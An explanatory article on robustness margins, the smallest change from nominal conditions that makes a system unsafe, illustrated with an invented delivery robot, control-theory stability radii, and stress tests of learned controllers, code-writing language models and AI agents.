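# Robustness margin: how far conditions can move from nominal before a system becomes unsafe

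## What a robustness margin measures

A robustness margin is the smallest change in operating conditions that makes a system unsafe, measured from the conditions its designers assumed. Engineers use it to compare designs and to judge how wrong their assumptions about the real world can be before a design becomes unsafe, which a pass-or-fail test at the expected conditions doesn't show. Control theorists have studied such margins for feedback systems since the 1980s, and researchers now look for them in neural network controllers trained by trial and error.

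Two radiation therapy machines show why that matters. A design flaw in the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses of radiation, and several of them died. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) compares a model of the Therac-25 with one of another machine, the Therac-20. The safety requirement is that an X-ray beam fires only when a component called the flattener is in place. Under normal conditions, the nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the words "beam ready", and presses "b". Both machines are safe when the nurse follows these steps, so testing them only under normal conditions would not reveal a difference. The Therac-25 also tolerates some departures from the steps, such as pressing enter or the up arrow repeatedly after choosing a mode. The Therac-20 tolerates all of those departures, as well as some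 that lead the Therac-25 to fire an X-ray beam without the flattener. The comparison exposed a software bug in the Therac-25, and fixing it in the model made both machines tolerate the same departures.

### The definition

Write e for the conditions: a list of quantities that describe the environment or the system's own state of repair, such as floor friction, sensor delay or changes to a model's weights. The nominal conditions, e₀, are those the designers built for or tested in. The safe region S contains all conditions under which the system meets its stated safety requirement. Finally there has to be a distance d(e, e₀), a rule that turns the difference between two sets of conditions into one number. The robustness margin is

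m = inf { d(e, e₀) : e ∉ S }

The margin is the smallest distance from nominal to any set of conditions outside the safe region. The symbol "inf" (infimum, the greatest lower bound) replaces "minimum" because there may be no smallest unsafe value. For example, if a vehicle must stop within 1.8 metres, a stopping distance of exactly 1.8 metres is safe and anything above it is unsafe, so no unsafe value comes first. The infimum is the distance from nominal to the limit itself. People still speak of the nearest failure, meaning the unsafe conditions closest to nominal, and in practice this imprecision doesn't matter. If no conditions are unsafe, the margin is infinite.

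The margin m is also the radius of the largest ball around e₀ that contains no unsafe conditions, where a ball of radius r consists of all conditions closer to e₀ than r. If r is no larger than m, the ball contains no unsafe conditions, because all of those lie at distance m or more. If r is larger than m, the ball must contain an unsafe condition, because otherwise r would be a lower bound on the distances to unsafe conditions, and m is the greatest such bound.

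Authors use the two versions interchangeably. *Robustness margin need not be a continuous function of the problem data* (Barmish, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1990) uses the second, defining the margin as the largest r for which a control system stays stable whenever its uncertain parameters lie within r of nominal. The "ball" in this paper is a box, since each parameter may move by up to r independently, but the proof does not depend on the shape. Having both versions is useful when nobody can compute m directly, because any failure gives an upper bound on the margin and a proof that some ball contains no failure gives a lower bound.

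The margin is zero when the nominal conditions e₀ are already unsafe, since the nearest failure is then at distance zero. It is also zero when e₀ is safe but on the boundary of S, with unsafe conditions arbitrarily close, so a system can pass its nominal test and still have no robustness.

If the safe region and the distance stay fixed, moving the nominal point e₀ by some amount changes the margin m by at most that amount, by the triangle inequality, so small errors in e₀ have little effect. Errors about the system can make the margin jump because they change the safe region. Barmish and colleagues constructed a feedback loop with two uncertain parameters whose margin is 0.234 at a loop gain of 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) but about 0.417 at gains slightly below that. At the slightly lower gain, a combination of parameters at distance 0.234 only nearly destabilises the loop, so it does not limit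 the margin. An engineer who correctly computes 0.417 still has what Barmish and colleagues call a "false sense of security", because a slightly higher gain would reduce the margin to 0.234.

### A robot that has to stop in time

An invented delivery robot makes the arithmetic concrete. It drives at v = 3 m/s and must stop within 1.8 m when a person steps in front of it. Two quantities describe its conditions: the friction between wheels and floor, and the delay between the sensor's first sight of the person and the moment the brakes bite. During the delay the robot rolls on at full speed. After that it brakes as hard as the floor allows. The stopping distance is

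D = v · delay + v² / (2 · friction · 9.81)

where 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. At the nominal friction of 0.60 and the nominal delay of 0.20 s, the robot rolls for 0.60 m and brakes over another 0.76 m. That makes 1.36 m, comfortably inside the limit.

If the floor becomes more slippery and the delay stays the same, the robot still rolls 0.60 m before braking, which leaves 1.20 m to stop. It needs all of that distance once friction has dropped to 9 / (2 · 9.81 · 1.20), or about 0.38, so the margin in friction is 0.218. If instead the sensor slows down and the floor stays the same, braking takes 0.76 m, so the robot can roll about 1.04 m first. At 3 m/s that takes 0.345 s, so the margin in delay is 0.145 s.

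A grippier floor or a faster sensor never makes this robot unsafe, so the margin does not count how far the safe region extends in those directions. We cannot yet compare 0.218 of friction with 0.145 seconds of delay because they have no common unit. A wet floor and a slow sensor together can also make the robot unsafe before either friction or delay reaches its own limit.

### What people mistake for the margin

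The robot stops at 1.36 m against a limit of 1.8 m, so it has 0.44 m to spare. This is a performance margin, the gap between a measured output and its limit, here in metres of stopping distance. The robustness margin is instead expressed in friction or delay. Converting between the two requires knowing how steeply the output responds to changing conditions, which a single nominal test does not measure. For example, a second robot drives at 3.5 m/s but has a quicker sensor, with a delay of 0.09 s. On the nominal floor it also stops in 1.36 m, with 0.44 m to spare. Its friction margin is smaller than the first robot's, at 0.180, because more of its stopping distance depends on the floor.

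Terminology makes this confusion worse. Engineers often write requirements for controllers in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the car always stays between the boundaries and under the speed limit". The notation comes with a numerical score. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* that if a signal is required to exceed 3, a signal of 5 scores 2. The field calls this score the "robustness value", although it is a performance margin.

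A performance margin can improve while the robustness margin collapses. Hinrichsen, Ilchmann and Pritchard (1992), in *A stability radius for time-varying linear systems*, warn that the rate at which a system's disturbances die out "may be a bad indicator for the robustness margin", and support this with a family of two-by-two systems. A similar example uses a linear system, in which a matrix sets how the state changes and disturbances die out when every eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part. Suppose the matrix has −k in both diagonal places, k³ in the top right corner and 0 in the bottom left. Both eigenvalues are −k, so a larger k means faster decay. But changing the bottom left entry from 0 to 1/k makes the eigenvalues 0 and −2k, and an eigenvalue of 0 means that some disturbances never die out. Raising k from 10 to 100 reduces the change needed to cause this from 0.1 to 0.01,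 so tuning this system for faster recovery also makes it less robust.

A robustness margin also differs from average performance under perturbation, which a tester measures by drawing conditions at random, running the system and averaging the results. The average depends on the range and distribution of the conditions drawn. If the delivery robot meets floors with friction spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, with the delay at its nominal value, its average stopping distance is 1.27 m and it never overshoots. If the spread runs from 0.3 to 0.9 instead, the average rises to 1.44 m, still far below the limit, but the robot overshoots on roughly one floor in seven. The margin in friction is 0.218 in both cases. The average is useful to someone who knows which floors the robot will meet and can accept some failures, but it does not show at what friction the robot first fails.

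The average distance of the failures from nominal is also a poor measure of the margin, because it can rise even when a search finds a closer failure. Zhang and colleagues ran two search methods against the same learned controller in a simulated task called CarCircle, and measured each failure's distance from nominal on a normalised scale. The first method found 22 failures at an average distance of 0.219, the nearest at 0.102. The second found 57 at an average distance of 0.454, the nearest at 0.068. The average roughly doubled, which would suggest a more tolerant controller, although the controller had not changed. The margin can be no larger than the distance to the nearest failure, so the second search lowered its upper bound by a third.

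A system with a larger volume of safe conditions can still have a smaller margin if its safe region is long and thin. Suppose two quantities describe the conditions, on comparable scales. One system is safe in a strip 20 units long and 0.2 units wide, with the nominal point in the middle. Another is safe only in a disc of radius 0.5 centred on its nominal point. The strip has an area of 4 and the disc about 0.79, so the first system's safe region is about five times as large, but its margin is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the disc. Conditions can move 10 units along the strip, but a move of 0.1 across it is enough to cause a failure. The margin also depends on where the nominal point lies. Moving it 0.45 units from the centre of the disc reduces the margin to 0.05 without changing the volume.

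### Where the measure comes from

The mathematics predates the machine-learning uses by decades. In the undated web page *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem*, the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich describes the "radius of stability" as the radius of the largest ball around a point in which every element meets the stability conditions. He dates the concept to around 1960. Early uses came from numerical analysis, where people designing step-by-step methods for solving differential equations wanted a wide region of stability.

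Laub (1979), in *Robust Stability of Linear Systems*, gave a general definition close to the modern one. He considered a vector of parameters for which some property holds, defined d as the minimum distance to parameters for which it fails, and called the property robust if d is large. His main example was matrix invertibility, where the distance from an invertible matrix A to the nearest matrix with no inverse is exactly 1/‖A⁻¹‖. A diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.01 has determinant 1, which seems safely far from 0, but the matrix is only 0.01 away from one with no inverse. Laub also remarked that d is often hard to compute or even estimate, and this remains the main difficulty outside the linear cases.

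Control theorists took up the idea in earnest when Hinrichsen and Pritchard introduced real and complex stability radii in *Stability radii of linear systems* (1986). The real radius allows only perturbations with real entries, while the complex radius also allows complex entries, so the complex radius can never exceed the real one. Their later paper with Ilchmann extended the complex radius to systems whose equations change over time, and described it as the distance to the set of systems that are not exponentially stable. This is m when the safe region is the set of exponentially stable systems. Other safe regions give other distances, and *Solving matrix nearness problems via Hamiltonian systems, matrix factorization, and optimization* (2022) groups many of them, including the distances to instability and to singularity, as distances "from good to bad systems". Research continues with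 *Characterization of stability radii for robustly asymptotically stable dissipative Hamiltonian differential-algebraic systems* (2026), which derives exact distances for cases in which perturbations can affect only some of a system's matrices.

Margin analysis was applied to learned controllers late, partly because nobody can write a short equation for what a neural network will do. Zhang and colleagues define the tolerance of such a controller as the largest set of parameter changes under which every possible run meets the requirement. They regard computing this safe region as intractable because it can have almost any shape and may even consist of separate pieces. They therefore look for the violation closest to nominal, and its distance from nominal is the margin. In their example CarRun, a simulated car must drive between two boundaries without exceeding a set speed. The car stays between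 the boundaries with the nominal multipliers, which are 20 for steering commands and 0.5 for speed commands. Under different multipliers, the same controller drives erratically and crosses a boundary. The nearest failure they found is at a normalised distance of 0.156.

Zhang and colleagues prefer failures close to nominal conditions to distant ones, arguing that small deviations are more likely to occur in practice. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects to using such a local measure when uncertainty is severe. Even when uncertainty is modest, Zhang and colleagues' argument holds only if conditions closer to nominal are more likely.

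## Choosing the nominal conditions, the safety requirement and the distance

Engineers choose which conditions to call nominal, how to measure distance from them, and which rule separates safe conditions from unsafe ones. Whether conditions closer to nominal are also more likely depends on the first two choices. Two teams can test the same robot without error and report different margins because they made different choices.

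### The nominal point

Engineers usually take the nominal conditions from the design documents, the test set-up, or a best estimate of where the system will work. These sources often give different values. The delivery robot's designers assumed a friction of 0.60. Suppose the test hall has a rubber floor with a friction of 0.70, and the hospital that buys the robot has polished floors that average 0.50. With the delay at 0.20 s, the robot overshoots on any floor with a friction below 0.382. The margin is therefore 0.218 from the design value, 0.318 from the test floor and 0.118 from the hospital floor. All three figures are correct, but a hospital that relies on the test-hall figure will overestimate its margin by a factor of more than 2.5.

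For a deployment decision, the right nominal point is usually the best estimate of conditions in the field, because the real conditions scatter around it. This estimate goes out of date. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators migrate databases, change data formats and update tool libraries after AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) have been tested. It recommends repeating the tests as these changes happen.

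Some engineers deliberately choose a pessimistic nominal point. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) modelled simulated cars with stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulator gave them, so that errors in the model would overstate the danger rather than understate it. That makes sense for a guarantee, but it distorts a margin measured from that point. If the robot's engineers believe friction is about 0.60 but set the nominal value to 0.50 to be careful, the margin shrinks to 0.118. Requiring that margin to cover the uncertainty in friction then counts the uncertainty twice.

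### The safety requirement

The robot described by the formula always stops in the same distance under the same conditions, so a yes-or-no safety requirement, such as its 1.8 m limit, is enough.

Even a yes-or-no rule can be wrong. One of the tests Rabanser and colleagues used, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The agents they compared on both the full and reduced sets had higher measured accuracy on the reduced set. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing fails the test, and a margin calculated from that key would put the edge of the safe region in the wrong place.

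Many systems also behave differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it, and agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run. A yes-or-no rule works badly here. If "safe" means that the system never fails, almost no conditions are safe, and if it means passing one test, the answer depends on luck. The usual solution is a ceiling on the failure rate. Write p(e) for the probability that the system breaks its requirement under conditions e, and p* for the highest probability anyone will accept. The safe region is then

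S = { e : p(e) ≤ p* }

and the margin depends on p*. Suppose the robot's delay varies from one stop to the next, following a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 s and a standard deviation of 0.02 s. The margin in friction is then as follows.

| Accepted rate of overshooting, per stop | Lowest safe friction | Margin in friction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.433 | 0.167 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.486 | 0.114 |
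| 1 in a billion | 0.546 | 0.054 |

The robot is the same in every row. A stricter ceiling can only remove conditions from the safe region, so the margin either shrinks or stays the same.

Older industries have adopted ceilings of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, a level in an international standard for safety equipment. SIL 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. They also cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A ceiling needs a unit, such as "per flight hour". A robot that overshoots once in 100,000 stops and makes 200 emergency stops a day will overshoot about once every 500 days, which a hospital might not accept.

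Margins for very low ceilings also depend on rare events that a bell curve leaves out. Suppose the sensor freezes for half a second once in 10,000 stops. The robot then rolls 1.5 m before it brakes and overshoots even on the nominal floor. The margin in the first row of the table barely changes, but the other two fall to zero because the overshoot rate under nominal conditions already exceeds their ceilings. A team would need about 300,000 consecutive stops without an overshoot, all under the same conditions, to be 95% confident that the overshoot rate is below 1 in 100,000.

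### Putting friction and delay on one scale

Under the yes-or-no rule, the robot's raw distance is 0.145 to its delay limit and 0.218 to its friction limit, so the delay limit looks nearer. Measuring the delay in milliseconds instead of seconds changes 0.145 to 145, which makes the friction limit look far nearer.

A common remedy is to divide each change by that quantity's standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. Suppose records from many buildings show a standard deviation of 0.08 for friction and 0.04 s for the robot's average delay. The friction limit is then 2.72 standard deviations from nominal and the delay limit is 3.63, so friction is the nearer limit. A floor slippery enough to cause an overshoot is therefore less unusual than a sensor slow enough to cause one.

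Both quantities can change at once. If friction falls by x standard deviations and the delay rises by y, the straight-line distance from nominal is √(x² + y²). The smallest distance at which the robot overshoots is 2.39. This occurs at a friction of about 0.438 and a delay of about 0.251 s, which are 2.02 and 1.27 standard deviations from nominal. Neither change alone makes the robot overshoot, since it stops in 1.65 m if only the friction changes and in 1.52 m if only the delay does. Engineers who vary one quantity at a time would miss this failure and report a margin of 2.72.

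Leaving any quantity off the list of conditions can hide a failure in the same way. Adding the robot's load or the slope of the floor can lower the margin but cannot raise it, because all the failures already found are still there.

### Combining several changes into one number

The straight-line rule is a norm, a rule that turns several changes into a single size. Other norms give the same robot different margins.

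The maximum norm counts only the largest of the scaled changes. It gives a margin of 1.73, because the robot overshoots once friction and delay are both 1.73 standard deviations worse than nominal. This norm suits parts that come with separate tolerances. If a supplier promises only that each part stays within its own limits, all the parts could be at their limits at once. Barmish and colleagues used a box for their feedback loop on the same reasoning.

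The sum norm adds the scaled changes and gives a margin of 2.72. The nearest failure involves friction only, because a slippery floor alone causes failure at a smaller total change than a mixture of a slippery floor and a slow sensor. Adding makes sense when all changes draw on the same limited resource, such as the money or time an attacker has for tampering.

Engineers who worry about broken parts may prefer to count how many quantities have changed, regardless of how much. The robot's margin is then 1, because a bad enough floor alone can make it unsafe.

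The straight-line norm suits quantities that vary independently and follow bell curves, because all conditions at the same scaled distance from nominal are then equally likely. Friction and delay may not be independent, though. Rain could wet the floor near an entrance and also fog the sensor. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

d(e, e₀) = √( (e − e₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − e₀) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the squared standard deviations, and its other entries record how the quantities move together. For the robot, this works out as

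d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between falls in friction and rises in delay. At ρ = 0 this is the straight-line rule again. At ρ = 0.5, bad floors and slow sensors tend to come together, and the margin drops from 2.39 to 1.98. At ρ = −0.5 they tend not to coincide, and the margin rises to 3.14. The standard deviations are the same in all three cases, so leaving out the correlation could push the estimate in either direction.

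The Mahalanobis distance is the best choice for someone who has plenty of field records and expects the pattern in them to last. With few records, it can dangerously overstate how safe the system is. Suppose friction and delay happened to have a correlation of 0.95 in the data. A sensor slow enough to cause an overshoot on a normal floor would then be 11.6 standard deviations from nominal, which makes it look practically impossible, even though a loose cable could cause it on any dry day. Records of ordinary variation are also a poor guide to what an attacker will do, because an attacker can pick whichever combination of conditions does the most harm.

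### Distances that count the wrong thing

A change in conditions may affect only part of the environment, as when a new cleaning product might make a few of a building's floors slippery. The Wasserstein distance compares the distributions of friction before and after the change by the smallest average movement that turns one into the other. Suppose every floor starts at a friction of 0.60. Lowering all of them to 0.57 gives a distance of 0.03, and so does lowering one floor in ten to 0.30. The robot copes easily with floors at 0.57 but overshoots on every floor at 0.30, so the distance is a poor measure of safety here.

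Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, define a distance that depends on the program's goals. They describe a program and its surroundings as a sequence of probability distributions over data. A penalty function scores each possible set of data against the program's goals, and the Wasserstein distance compares the distributions by these penalties instead of by the raw data. The overall distance is the largest one at any moment. If the penalty were the number of metres by which the robot overshoots, the building with floors at 0.57 would be at distance zero from the original, and the building with some floors at 0.30 would not.

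Engineers can take this too far. If they measured the robot's distance only by the metres that a change in conditions adds to the stopping distance, they would get the performance margin of 0.44 m again.

Researchers often model a controller and its surroundings as a safety game, in which the two take turns to move and the controller loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. They use these games to build shields, which override any action that could lead to a violation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues gave each state two scores. The "robustness value" is the number of moves on the shortest path to an unsafe state, and the "controllability value" is the longest observation delay at which the controller can still guarantee safety. In their driving simulation, a pedestrian can walk one metre in each half-second step. If the car's information is three steps old, the car has to plan for the pedestrian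 being anywhere up to three metres from where it last saw them.

A state can be many moves from danger and still be unsafe when observations arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), proves that for any delay and any distance, there is a game with a state at least that many moves from the nearest unsafe state where the controller cannot guarantee safety. The proof starts with a game in which the surroundings choose one of two paths, and the controller learns which only after it has to act. The safe move on one path is unsafe on the other, so no plan works for both. Adding more hidden choices lengthens the route to danger without giving the controller a safe plan. Conversely, if the surroundings never have a choice, a controller that remembers its own moves always knows where it is, so even a state close to danger can tolerate any delay.

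These are extreme constructions, and in practice the two scores mostly agreed. Cano Córdoba tested shields in a grid game where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child. With observations three steps late, shields that maximised the number of moves to danger intervened an average of 122.0 times per 2,000 steps, compared with 122.7 for shields that maximised the tolerable delay. Counting moves takes much less computation, so it is a reasonable shortcut for choosing between actions that the shield has already classified as safe. It cannot replace a margin in delay, because it measures how close the system is to danger while the delay stays the same. The controllability value is a margin in delay, with zero delay as the nominal point.

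### Inputs that change one word at a time

Wording changes in discrete steps, unlike friction, which can fall by any amount, however small. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) address this for language models that write programs from plain-English descriptions. They take the original description of a task as the nominal point and ask how far the wording can move before the model writes a program that behaves differently.

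When the conditions are the wording of a task, the minimal distance to failure is the distance from the original wording to the closest rewording on which the model fails. This is the margin m. The maximal safe distance is the distance to the farthest rewording such that the model handles it and every closer one correctly. For a continuous condition such as friction, the two distances are equal, because there is always another value just short of the limit. With sentences there can be a gap. Suppose the possible rewordings lie at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the model first fails at 0.9. The minimal distance to failure is then 0.9 and the maximal safe distance is 0.5, because there is no rewording in between.

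The gap matters because any real list of rewordings is incomplete. A user may think of a sentence at distance 0.6, and the model might fail on it, so the smaller number is safer to report.

Paul and colleagues tested four models on 900 Java programming tasks, chosen at random from a larger collection. To reword a task, they replaced up to five of its words with near neighbours from GloVe, a system that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. This gave an average of about 236 rewordings per task. They gave these to the model in order of distance from the original task, and stopped when the new program behaved differently from the original one on automatically generated tests. They repeated the experiment with ten ways of measuring the distance between two texts.

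On average, models first failed after two or three words had been replaced, each by roughly its second- or third-nearest neighbour. They failed sooner on more complex tasks. These numbers come from four models dating from 2023 or earlier (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama2-13B and Falcon), which newer models have long since overtaken, but the method still applies to current ones.

One weakness is that GloVe's neighbours are not always synonyms. The second-nearest word to "write" is "read", and the second-nearest to "character" is "protagonist". A model that responds to "read a Java program" with a different program has arguably understood the request. Paul and colleagues deliberately kept such rewordings because real users also choose the wrong word, but some of the failures they counted may be correct answers to a different question. Their formal rule also compares each program with the one the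 model wrote for the original wording, so a model that is wrong in the same way every time would pass. Comparing each program with a reference solution, which they describe elsewhere, would avoid this. Their procedure also tries each rewording only once, so a program that changes by chance looks the same as one that changes because of the wording. Testing a limit on the failure rate would require repeated runs.

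The choice of text distance also affected the results. A measure based on a language model's judgement of meaning separated Gemini Pro from all three other models with statistical confidence. None of the other measures did, and two could not separate any pair of models. Paul and colleagues conclude that the choice has little effect, because the measures rank the models in broadly the same order. That may be enough for ranking models, but not for determining whether a particular model tolerates a particular change, because the same model can score 0.53 on one measure and 11.5 on another, and neither score can be converted into the other.

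Their scores are also averages over all 900 tasks. Each task has its own nominal point and margin, so a good average can include many tasks on which changing a single word can cause a failure. An operator would learn more from the share of tasks whose margin falls below a chosen distance.

### Agents and changes with no common unit

An agent faces several kinds of change at once. A tool may time out, a database may return dates in a new format, or a customer may ask to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". These changes have no natural common scale, so it isn't obvious how many reworded requests equal one time-out.

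Rabanser and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring performance instead of distance. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. They made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, altered data formats at what they call medium intensity, and reworded every task in five ways. For each kind of change, they divided the agent's accuracy under the change by its accuracy without it, and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and for changed formats, but scores for rewording varied much more.

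A ratio like this is easy to compute and shows which kind of change hurts most at the sizes tested, but it does not show how far conditions can move. A score near 1 for tool faults means that a failure probability of 0.2 did little damage on average, but the agent might collapse at 0.3 or cope until 0.9. The ratio also leaves out the failure rate itself. An agent whose accuracy stays at 40% scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 80% scores 0.89. If the operator accepts failure on at most a quarter of tasks, the first agent is outside the safe region even under nominal conditions, while the second stays inside it after the drop.

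Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical faults well but do poorly with rephrased instructions. The contrast holds for the disturbances they used, but it depends on how large they made each one. With more frequent faults and milder rewordings, the order might reverse. Their overall robustness score is the unweighted average of the three ratios, which treats the three disturbances as equally important.

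*ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes an agent's reliability as a surface R(k, ε, λ), with separate axes for consistency over repeated runs, changes to the task, and faults in the tools. In 1,280 trials with two models, changes to the task alone lowered reliability by 8.8%. The most damaging tool fault, a limit on how often the agent may call a tool, lowered it by 2.5%. These two percentages are also hard to compare, because they depend on how large each disturbance was. But an operator can set a maximum failure rate and use a surface like this to find the point along each axis where the agent exceeds it, which gives a margin for each kind of change in its own units.

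Operators with good logs could compare different kinds of change by how rare each one is, as standard deviations do for the robot. If one request in five uses unfamiliar wording and one tool call in 5,000 times out, the unfamiliar wording is closer to nominal. A new product has no logs, so its operator can only report the margins separately. The operator should also test combinations, because an agent that copes with a time-out and with an odd request may still fail when both happen in the same conversation.

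## Searching for the nearest failure

Once engineers have fixed the nominal point, the safety requirement and the distance measure, they can measure the margin by looking for failures. Any failure they find gives an upper bound on the margin, because the nearest failure cannot be farther away than that one. If the delivery robot overshoots under conditions 2.83 standard deviations from nominal, its margin is at most 2.83. Further testing can lower this bound by finding a closer failure, but it cannot raise it.

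A search that finds no failures gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the margin. Even after ten thousand safe tests, the robot could still overshoot under conditions between two of those tested, and ruling that out takes a proof.

Most searches run in simulators, so their bounds apply to the simulated system. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) studies a controller for J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. In successful simulated turns, the peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s². A real car made two slower turns, with peaks of 1.55 and 4.88 m/s². The simulated forces reached about ten times the friction limit, which no real tyre could produce, so the lower speed doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers drove the real car only where the simulator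 predicted success. That was sensible, since a failed J-turn can roll a car over, but they therefore never checked a simulated failure against a real one.

### Grids and bisection

With two or three quantities, the simplest method is a grid. If the robot's engineers test every combination of lost friction and added delay from 0 to 4 standard deviations, in steps of 1, they run 25 tests. In the nearest failure they find, both quantities are 2 standard deviations worse than nominal, a straight-line distance of 2.83, so the margin is at most 2.83. Halving the step takes 81 tests and lowers this bound to 2.50, still above the true margin of 2.39. Grids become impractical as the number of quantities grows, because nine levels for each of eight quantities would take 43 million tests.

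Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran a full grid of 1,152 simulated J-turns, varying the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre, and the thresholds at which the controller starts to steer and to counter-steer. As a check on the set-up, they also varied the time of day and how long each simulation continued after the manoeuvre, and neither made a difference. The controller had succeeded in about 90% of runs under the conditions its developers used, but it succeeded in only 16.9% of the grid runs. That percentage depends on the range of the grid, so the pattern of failures is more informative. Counter-steering later helped when the car reversed at 10 m/s but prevented it from completing the turn at 6 m/s, so varying one threshold at a time would have given misleading results.

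Bisection takes fewer tests when the engineers already know which direction to examine. They start with one safe point and one unsafe point, test the point halfway between them, replace the safe or unsafe point with it depending on the result, and repeat. Suppose they worsen friction and delay by equal numbers of standard deviations. The robot is safe at distance 0 and overshoots at distance 4. It then stops in time at 2, overshoots at 3 and at 2.5, and stops in time at 2.25 and 2.375. These five tests place the limit between 2.375 and 2.5, and five more would narrow the gap to 0.004. The limit in this direction is 2.44, slightly above the true margin, because the nearest failure involves more lost friction and less delay.

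Bisection works only if the line crosses from safe to unsafe just once. If a system fails between 1 and 1.5, recovers, and fails again beyond 3, the first test at 2 comes out safe and the engineers never test below 2.

More elaborate searches can also miss small pockets. Chandra Shekar and colleagues replayed a search that needed fewer tests against their full grid. It tested the corners, bisected between passing and failing points, probed the middle, and then tested the neighbours of every passing point. In 631 tests, it found 181 of the 195 passing runs. The 14 it missed were at two pairs of thresholds where success was rare and all 68 of the search's tests failed. Missing a few successes doesn't harm a safety assessment, but a small pocket of failures inside a mostly safe region would be just as easy to miss, and the engineers would then overestimate the margin.

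### Letting an optimiser choose the direction

A grid spends most of its tests far from the nearest failure, and bisection needs a direction to start with. An optimiser looks for the direction and the distance together, by solving

minimise d(e, e₀) subject to e ∉ S

The performance margin shows which changes bring the system closer to its limit. Near nominal, losing one standard deviation of friction adds about 0.10 m to the robot's stopping distance, and one standard deviation of extra delay adds 0.12 m. The engineers therefore change friction and delay in that ratio, bisect along the resulting line, and find a failure at a distance of 2.48. The floor is more slippery at that point, and the same two changes add 0.17 m and 0.12 m. Bisecting again from nominal in the new ratio gives 2.40, and one more round gives 2.39.

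This works because the robot has a smooth formula and a single nearest failure. A neural network controller has no simple formula, and its performance margin can have many dips where a search that only follows the slope gets stuck. So engineers often use evolutionary methods, which test a batch of candidates, keep the best, and draw the next batch around them.

### Tolerance falsification

Zhang and colleagues developed their 2024 method, tolerance falsification, for such controllers. A controller may cope with changed conditions from one starting position and fail from another, so Zhang and colleagues put one search inside another:

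1. The outer search proposes a batch of changed conditions, such as sharper steering or a heavier vehicle.
2. For each set of conditions, the inner search varies how the run starts and looks for the run with the lowest performance margin. A negative value means that the controller has broken its requirement.
3. The outer search scores each set of conditions, using its distance from nominal and the worst run found, and draws the next batch around the best ones.
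4. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Both searches use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of changes have worked well and spreads its next batch along them.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a one-layer search, in which an existing tool varies everything at once and minimises the sum of the distance and the performance margin. Minimising this sum can wrongly favour a more distant failure because it is more severe. For example, a failure with a distance of 0.1 and a performance margin of −0.01 has a sum of 0.09, while one with a distance of 0.3 and a performance margin of −0.5 has a sum of −0.2, so the tool favours the second.

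They also tried adding a heuristic to the two-layer search. Learned controllers tend to overfit the conditions they trained in, so the heuristic compares the worst run under changed conditions with the worst run under nominal ones. If the two runs look very different, the controller is probably closer to failing. In CarRun, for example, two sets of conditions had similar distances from nominal (0.190 and 0.184) and similar worst performance margins (0.130 and 0.125). But their similarity scores were 0.900 and 0.995, so the conditions that scored 0.900 were the more promising place to look for a failure.

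Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated systems and ran every method three times. Each run had a budget of 10,000 simulations, which the two-layer searches split into 100 simulations for each of 100 sets of conditions. The table gives the smallest normalised distance at which each method found a failure.

| System and task | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with heuristic |
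|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft upright | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle: drive round a circle between walls | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun: drive between two boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance from the car ahead | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank: keep the water near a set level | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

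On LunarLander, the two-layer search found 74 failures, the nearest very close to nominal conditions. The one-layer search used up its budget three times without finding any. An engineer who had only the one-layer result might have wrongly concluded that the lander tolerates everything in the tested range.

A better search finds failures closer to nominal conditions, which reduces the reported margin. In CarCircle, the margin fell by more than half. A large reported margin may therefore mean that the controller tolerates large changes in conditions, or that the search missed closer failures. A buyer can compare two controllers fairly only if both were tested with the same search method and search budget.

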